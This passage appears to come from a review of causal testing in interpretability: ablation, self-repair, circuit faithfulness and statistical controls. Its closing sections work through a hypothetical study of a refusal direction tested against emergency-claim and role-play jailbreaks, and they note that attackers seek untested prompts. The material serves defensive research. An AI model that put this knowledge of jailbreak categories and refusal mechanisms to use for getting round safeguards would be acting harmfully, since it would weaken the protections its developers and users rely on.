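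Another part of the measured repair comes from components that ordinarily lower the correct answer's logit. Suppose a head adds 1 to that logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net increase of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The standard calculation then counts 0.7 as repair, even though nothing has taken over the head's job.

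Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the last MLP layer of several models, but different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the words they examined. The total amount of repair also varied widely from word to word, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

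Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these contributions on the name task. The harm to the output equals the direct contribution that the ablation removes, minus compensation from three sources: weaker suppression, the net response of all other components, and the change in normalisation. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the name, compensation totalled 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for about 0.14.

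They also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they looked at the point where the ablated heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compensation | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the output | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the ordinary run | 1.1 | 0.2 |

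The smaller model more than made up for the loss, while the larger one made up about a quarter of it. One reason is that heads in the smaller model had been suppressing the right name much more strongly, so there was more suppression to remove. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the ablated heads were useless in the smaller model and important in the larger one, although their direct contribution was the same in both. Researchers therefore cannot compare ablation scores from different models unless they also measure the compensation.

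Gupta and colleagues found compensation after changes to weights too. When they stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 logits. They used a deliberately crude method of reducing precision, so the figures don't show how well a commercial compression tool would perform.

### Does the response begin only after the damage?

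In the small example, b = 0.7x − 0.7m, so m always lowers b by 0.7 for each unit of m's output. In the ordinary run the two terms cancel and b is 0. Ablating m removes the second term, leaving b = 0.7x. The word "backup" suggests something different, a component that switches on when another one fails.

A single ablation can't distinguish this backup from one that switches on only when m reaches 0. Intermediate values of m can:

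| Value of m | Proportional backup | Backup with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a range of values and measured how much various later components contributed to the verdict at each value.

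They describe each setting as a dose. The neuron's ordinary value is a dose of 1, its value on the partner statement is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, is 0. Suppose a neuron is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of activation is one unit of dose. Ablating the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. Only replacing the value with 4 would remove the signal.

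Between doses of 1 and −1, most of the later components responded roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the dose is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core neurons. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so these components worked against the core signal and contributed more as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses, and these lines also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

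Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed such a line, each with a negative slope. They conclude that compensation is a fixed relation that already holds before any ablation.

This is good evidence against a switch in the components that fit the line. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, another smooth curve might fit equally well, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. They selected the components because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate for the whole network.

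Similar evidence exists for whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. This happens in ordinary runs on almost every word. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added some of it back. The pattern is absent early in training and develops later, so the layers learn it together.

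It can't fully explain backup heads, however, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model family in which Wang and colleagues discovered those heads.

### Does compensation violate modularity?

The single component b still applies the same function when its input changes, but that tells us little about whether a higher-level explanation is correct.

A circuit description with fixed contributions fails when a researcher intervenes on m in the small example. The description y = m fits every ordinary run, because m always equals x and b is always 0. But when a researcher sets m to 0, the description predicts an output of 0, and the network gives 2.8. In Haavelmo's terms, y = m is a confluent relation, which holds only while nobody interferes with m.

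Adding the backup's equation to the description solves the problem in the example. Writing that equation for a language model may be much harder. The straight lines found by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a simple equation sometimes exists over a limited range. But Rushing and Nanda saw variation from one word to the next, which suggests that one equation won't cover every prompt. An explanation that omits the backups can still be correct about the intact network, as long as it doesn't cover what happens when someone removes a component.

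Philosophers of biology have discussed the same problem with gene knockouts. Biologists often disable a gene to find out what it does, but sometimes the animal develops normally because other genes compensate. In *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (2008), Sandra Mitchell used such cases to question Woodward's requirement of modularity. If the rest of the genetic network reorganises after a knockout, the intervention has changed more than one causal relation, and the altered animal may be a poor guide to how the gene works in a normal one.

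Woodward's account suggests the reply that if other genes become more active because they respond to the missing product as they always would, their mechanisms are intact and only their values have changed. Modularity fails only if the rules by which they respond have changed too. These possibilities can be hard to tell apart in an animal, partly because a knockout usually lasts throughout development.

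The effect of disabling a part can also depend on how it is disabled. Rossi and colleagues reported in 2015 that zebrafish with a disabling mutation in the gene egfl7 had no obvious defects, whereas temporarily blocking the gene's product in other zebrafish damaged their blood vessels. Related genes had become more active in the mutants but not in the other fish.

An ablation during a single run leaves the weights fixed and can change only values, so Mitchell's objection does not apply to it at the level of single components. Training a network without a component is more like raising an animal without a gene. The remaining weights adapt, and the trained network may do the task differently. If it still succeeds, the component was not needed for learning the task, but we learn little about what the component does in the original network.

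### Causes that hide each other

Ablation can miss a cause even when no other component responds. Suppose the output y is the larger of two components' values, m and b, and both are 4. Removing either component leaves y at 4 because the other stays at 4. Philosophers call this overdetermination, since either component alone is enough to produce the output.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that interpretability research inherits this problem from the counterfactual theory of causation. In the philosopher David Lewis's original 1973 version of that theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. An effect with several sufficient causes doesn't depend on any one of them, so tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss them all.

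Measuring the direct effect helps with compensation but not with overdetermination. In the earlier example, holding the backup at its ordinary value of 0 and removing m lowers y from 4 to 0. But when y is the larger of m and b, and both are 4, removing m while holding b at its ordinary value leaves y at 4. To detect m's contribution, the researcher has to remove b first and then test m.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method. They compare the effect of ablating each component before and after removing a known set of other components. Let y be the larger of m and b again, with m = 4 and b = 3, and let n be a third component that is also 3 but has no connection to the output. In the intact network, b and n have equal activations, and y stays at 4 if either is ablated or changed slightly. After m is removed, ablating b lowers y from 3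 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on activations, single ablations and small changes in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component.

On the name task, removing the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The new method gave a backup a higher score than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the new method's figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

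The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then mattered, so a similar method should find the same heads. Gong and colleagues' further test is more convincing. They removed the name movers but held the outputs of the heads they had found at their ordinary values, and the preference for the right name dropped sharply. Someone must still choose the first set of components, and a poor choice could make the method miss other backups.

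A component can have no net effect in the ordinary run and still respond to changes of any size in another component, as b does in the equation b = 0.7x − 0.7m. Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant therefore need not contradict the finding that they are at work all along. Testing a particular head with partial changes to the other component would show whether it responds in this way.

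### Concepts that carry extra information

Developers can also build a network around variables that people understand. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts concepts from an input, such as the colour of a bird's wings from a photograph. A second part predicts the answer, such as the species, from those concepts alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, a user can correct it and run the second part again. This correction is an intervention on a high-level variable, and it helps only if the second part uses that variable as the concept the user has in mind.

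In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a model whose first part predicts concepts and whose second part uses them to predict an answer. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions, which stay fixed. In joint training, both parts learn together, with separate losses for errors in the concepts and in the answer. On photographs of birds, joint training identified the species most accurately, but the independently trained model benefited more when the researchers corrected its predicted concepts.

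Joint training can make corrections less useful. Suppose, for example, that two species have red wings, one large and one small, and the only concept is "red wings". The loss for the answer rewards the model for passing on the bird's size as well. The model could do this by giving the concept a value of 0.9 for the large species and 0.7 for the small one. Both values are above 0.5, so the model appears to recognise red wings perfectly. The second part then chooses the large species if the value is above 0.8, the small one if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and some other bird if it is below 0.5.

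Suppose a blurred photograph of the small species produces a value of 0.4. The user sees that the wings are red and changes the value to 1. The second part then wrongly predicts the large species. Only a value between 0.5 and 0.8 would give the right answer, and the meaning of "red wings" gives the user no reason to choose one. The correction violates Woodward's fourth condition for an intervention on wing colour because it also changes the information about size.

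Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concepts can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this. Sequential training has this problem too, because the second part still learns from predicted values such as 0.7 and 0.9. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the information about size in the example, but then the model could not tell the two red-winged species apart. The underlying problem is that the list of concepts is incomplete, and joint training hides this by passing on the missing information another way.

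### Training for autonomous parts

If joint training creates unwanted dependence, a developer can change what the training rewards. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), includes patching experiments in the loss. The developer chooses an algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and trains the weights so that patching a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the map between the algorithm's variables and the network.

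In the earlier example, where the algorithm computes S = a + b and then adds c, the patched output should be 12. If copying the activations assigned to S gives 7 instead, half the squared error is 12.5, and gradient descent changes the weights to reduce it. Geiger and colleagues tested this training method on vision, following written instructions, and logical inference between sentences. It outperformed data augmentation and training on several objectives at once, and the networks matched the intended algorithm more closely.

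The method checks only the patches the developer includes. Suppose another neuron supplies a + b whenever the part assigned to S is set to 0. If a and b are always positive, no patch from a real input sets that part to 0, so the network can pass every test in training and still compensate when someone ablates the part to zero. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter version of the method, which also penalises components outside the intended circuit if patching them affects the output. This removes components that carry the information in ordinary runs, but a dormant backup would also pass, because patching it has no effect while the main part is working.

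*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a network learns something instead of specifying an algorithm. For chosen training examples, the developer updates only the weights in a selected part of the network. The aim is to concentrate an ability there, so that ablating that part later removes the ability. This worked in small language models, and the ability was also harder to restore by further training than after some other removal methods. Ablating the part is closer to the test that compensation requires, because it checks what the rest of the network can do without that part.

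## How can a particular causal explanation be tested against these conditions?

Developers rarely train networks to have autonomous parts, so researchers usually have to test explanations of networks that were not designed to be explained. The table lists the tests in a sensible order.

| Step | Condition it tests | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| State the quantity, the interventions and the inputs | Invariance over a stated range | No result could count against the claim |
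| Vary the inputs | Invariance across inputs, with no accidental equalities | The effect comes from a few prompts or disappears with a new template |
| Vary the replacement values | Invariance across interventions | A component matters under only one kind of ablation |
| Vary the strength of the change | No reliance on dormant pathways | The effect appears only outside the normal range of activations |
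| Change several components together | Autonomy of the named parts, with no hidden compensation | Other components take over, or the effect needs a part that the explanation omits |
| Use held-out inputs | An alignment map that has not memorised its examples | Accuracy drops |
| Use random controls | An alignment map that cannot match just anything | The control also succeeds |

Stating the claim comes first because the same result can refute one claim and leave another untouched.

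### What kind of claim is it?

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims with Pearl's ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The table shows how this applies to their refusal example, in which people use jailbreak prompts to try to get past the model's refusals.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
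|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbreak that worked, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

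The top two rungs are easy to confuse. Language models often pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt in 30 of every 100 runs, and in 80 of every 100 after an intervention. A researcher wants to know whether the intervention would have caused a refusal in a particular run where the model complied. At most 30 of the 80 refusals can come from runs that would have ended in refusal anyway, so at least 50 of the 70 compliant runs must switch to refusal. The two rates therefore show only that the probability of a switch in that run is between 71% and 100%. If the researcher saved the run's random numbers, they can find out by repeating it with the same numbers and the intervention.

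Joshi and colleagues say that patching usually can't support counterfactual claims, because such claims require a structural model of whatever else produced the original output. That seems too strict for a single activation. If the input, weights and random numbers are recorded, the network is its own structural causal model, and rerunning it with the activation changed shows what the output would have been. The objection applies to high-level variables, such as whether the model treats a request as harmful, because the researcher first has to know which activations to change.

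In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical example is a paper describing a patching result as finding "the circuit". They don't call these claims errors, because they assigned common verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder, and some researchers may use those verbs more loosely.

### Writing the claim down

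Asiaee provides a useful template for the first step. The quantity is an average score over a stated mix of inputs and a stated mix of interventions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery a patch produces. Two researchers who use the same network and score but different mixes of interventions estimate different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

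The claim also needs its assumptions. In *Position*, the 2026 paper on stating causal assumptions, Lin and Liu list three for activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score reflects the property that the claim is about.

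Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state any. None tested whether an assumption was false, although three included a partial check. Half treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what must be true for the score to support it.

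The audit is small, and one person coded the papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where no such section could appear. Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues' paper on the name task for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. This is unfair because Makelov and colleagues' paper came out a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

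The assumptions a paper needs depend on its claim. Claiming that "this circuit is how the model chooses the name" requires assuming that the circuit is complete, but claiming that "patching this head changes the answer" does not.

### Do the results depend on the prompts?

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports the exact causal effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. A connection's effect often varied by about half its average size. Most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients, and with that method the variation was often larger than the average effect.

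To find a circuit, researchers average these scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages, so small changes in the data can change which connections they keep. The paper measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten connections each that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

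Across three models and three tasks, circuits from resampled versions of the same data overlapped by 0.56 on average. The overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers generated new data or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the network lacks a stable mechanism. The circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so an ordinary performance test would probably have rejected many of them. High overlap doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either, because resampling can't distinguish two quantities that always agree in the data. To distinguish them, researchers need prompts in which they differ.

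A fixed circuit can match the model on average but not on individual prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name when they ablated the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

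The circuit's score also depends on how researchers average across prompts. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both add up to 5, so the circuit scores 100% if researchers average the preferences before dividing the circuit's by the model's. If they divide first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither average shows that the circuit is wrong on both prompts, so researchers should also report individual results and the worst case.

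### Do they depend on the replacement?

The same paper, from 2024, identifies six choices behind an ablation test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them
- what values to use as replacements
- which positions in the text to change
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

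Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of choices. On the name task, the circuit that had scored 87% could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on these choices. Replacing connections at the positions named in the circuit best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but it gave a median score well above 100%.

The paper also describes a tiny network compiled from a program, so its workings were known in advance. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are x's. One attention head takes only positional information directly from the input, and that information is the same for every text. Resampling therefore leaves it intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection looks essential. Three automatic search methods based on resampling were perfect when judged by the resampling circuit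 but seemed to make mistakes when judged by the zero-ablation circuit.

A disagreement between resampling and zero ablation doesn't refute an explanation with a stated scope. An explanation of how a model chooses between two names can leave out whatever makes the model produce a name at all, so resampling is a suitable test. An explanation of the whole answer has to include what makes the model produce a name, and it fails if zero ablation shows that a component outside the circuit is essential.

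### How large a change, and to how many parts?

Results can also change with the strength of an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* added random noise to the numbers that represent each word in a prompt, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The resulting circuits depended on the strength, and how closely they agreed varied most near 0.2. If an effect appears only at high strengths, it may come from a dormant pathway. An effect that grows steadily within the normal range is better evidence for the explanation, though some dormant pathways stay within that range too.

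The result of a test can depend just as much on how many parts are changed together. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and tested simpler versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units between two images, in both the original network and the simpler one, and checked whether they still agreed. The most accurate version, which kept the units whose activations varied most, agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

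The simpler network therefore approximates the original well when about 26 units change, but not when about 128 do. Swapping half the units can mix two digits in a way that no image would, so the lower score is weak evidence of how well the simpler network explains ordinary runs.

Besides changing random groups, researchers should remove the components they name together with any likely backups, because one can compensate for the loss of the other and hide its importance. If the explanation relies on a learned direction, they should change the parts of that direction separately and also ablate the whole direction, which can expose a parasite feature.

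### Held-out inputs and random controls

Held-out inputs should differ from the originals in every way the explanation treats as irrelevant, including the template. A parasite feature can pass even this test, so researchers also need controls where the method ought to fail.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries on average if no head had any effect. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 144.

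Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose running the same analysis on versions of the network with random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

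Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed this second comparison only in the middle layers.

These experiments didn't test interventions, but the same calculation works for a patching score. It would have exposed the non-linear maps that found an algorithm in untrained language models. Méloux and colleagues call the test a very low bar, and a trained network could pass it because it has learned something other than the proposed algorithm. Stricter controls keep the trained weights and change only the claim, as in the search for a carry that adds 7. For a direction that changes behaviour, researchers can try random directions of the same length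 to check whether any push of that size would have had the same effect.

### How many runs are enough?

If a researcher decides on n runs in advance, a simple 95% confidence interval for an average score extends this far on either side:

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

For 2,000 runs, this is 0.030. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another opportunity for them to look good by chance.

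Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, allows for this. It produces an interval after every run, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true average. The simplest version replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.05 × 6/(π²n²). These smaller chances of error add up to 0.05 over all values of n. This makes the interval wider, so that it extends 0.070 on either side after 2,000 runs.

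A more efficient version treats each score as a bet. It tests whether the true average could be 0.90 by having an imaginary gambler start with 1 and bet that the scores will be higher. If the average is 0.90, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test rejects 0.90 if the gambler gets there. If every score is 1 and the gambler always makes the largest bet allowed, each run multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.90) = 1.05, and the gambler passes 20 after 62 runs.

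Asiaee applied both versions to five circuits for the name task, each with 3 to 13 heads. Restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs recovered 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 to 118 prompts. The simpler version needed nearly 2,000 prompts for the three largest circuits and couldn't certify the other two with that many.

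Researchers can also concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results. Suppose 90% of the changes a claim covers are mild and 10% are severe, and the explanation is always right about the mild changes and always wrong about the severe ones. Its true score is 0.9, but if a researcher tests equal numbers of each, the plain average is only 0.5. To correct this, the researcher weights each result by the share of that type of change in the claim divided by its share in the test. The weights are 1.8 for mild changes and 0.2 for severe ones, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9.

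The guarantee applies only to the chosen score and mix of interventions. On the digit task, one measure of agreement gave 0.67 and another gave 0.58 when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, and their intervals did not overlap. For the name task, Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as 100%, so a patch that greatly overshot on some prompts would still get a perfect score on them.

The certificate also doesn't show that the explanation is right. The smallest certified circuit has three name movers, and its certificate covers what happens when a researcher restores them. It doesn't show that the model needs them, since backup heads can supply the name when those are missing. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a quantity reliably but cannot establish that an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. For example, the false hypothesis y = 4 − h2 fits every patch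 between the original two inputs, so it would score perfectly each time and receive a certificate within about a hundred runs.

### Testing a claim about refusal

Suppose researchers find that adding a direction v to one layer's activations makes a model refuse more jailbreaks, and they claim that v is the refusal mechanism. The hypothetical results below show how the procedure would change that claim.

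The researchers first restate the claim as the change in the share of English jailbreaks the model refuses when they add v at that layer. They limit the strength of the addition to the average difference along v between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. They also check how they score refusals, because counting every reply that begins with an apology would include replies that apologise and then give the dangerous instructions.

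Adding v raises refusals from 20% to 85% on the prompts used to find it. The rise is 70 points for jailbreaks that claim an emergency but only 10 points for role-play, so the researchers report the two separately. When they also add v to harmless requests, the model starts refusing to give recipes. The direction therefore affects refusal whether or not a request is harmful, so it is a poor candidate for a variable that represents harm.

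Next, they remove v's contribution from plainly worded harmful requests, which the model normally refuses 95% of the time. Refusals fall to 40% when they set the contribution to zero, 45% when they replace it with its average over harmless prompts, and 50% when they replace it with its values from individual harmless prompts. The effect doesn't depend much on the choice of replacement. But the model still refuses at least 40% of these requests, so v can't be the only cause of refusal.

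Adding v at half strength raises refusals by about half as much. At four times the strength, the model produces nonsense, which confirms that the claim needs an upper limit. Holding later neurons within their ordinary ranges removes only a tenth of the effect, so most of it does not depend on obviously unusual activations. Removing v together with a second direction in a later layer lowers the refusal rate for plainly worded harmful requests to 5%, so an explanation of refusal would have to include both directions.

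Finally, they test 1,000 new jailbreaks of kinds they did not use to find v. Refusals rise by 40 points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 49 points if they chose the number of prompts in advance. This interval is twice the width given by the formula above because the change on each prompt can range from −1 to 1. Twenty random directions of the same length raise refusals by at most 6 points, which gives a p-value of 0.048.

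The strongest conclusion these results support is that adding v at this layer, within the stated strengths, raises refusals by 31 to 49 points on average for jailbreaks like those in the final test. They also show that v contributes to ordinary refusals, but is not the only thing that does. They don't show that v is *the* refusal mechanism, that it represents harm, or that adding it will stop jailbreaks nobody has tried.

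Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a direction made a model refuse. To treat such a direction as an internal variable, they would want evidence that its effect holds for other kinds of input and is specific to refusal. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal abstraction predicts.

### Does a useful intervention need an explanation?

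A developer who only wants fewer successful jailbreaks may take the pragmatic view and not care whether v is a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 defence of this view by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards a real goal. This avoids relying on internal measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. A method can score well on such measures while revealing little about what the network has learned.

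Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, v might work by making the model more sensitive to the odd formatting of the test jailbreaks. It would then do well throughout the test but fail on a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences. They point to similar failures in practice, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

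Researchers who take a pragmatic view of explanation still need the procedure. Méloux and colleagues hold such a view, and they want researchers to specify which causal questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors.

The reply from Joshi and colleagues matters less when a developer can test v on the same kinds of prompts that users will send. That is hard with jailbreaks, because attackers will look for prompts that the developer did not test.
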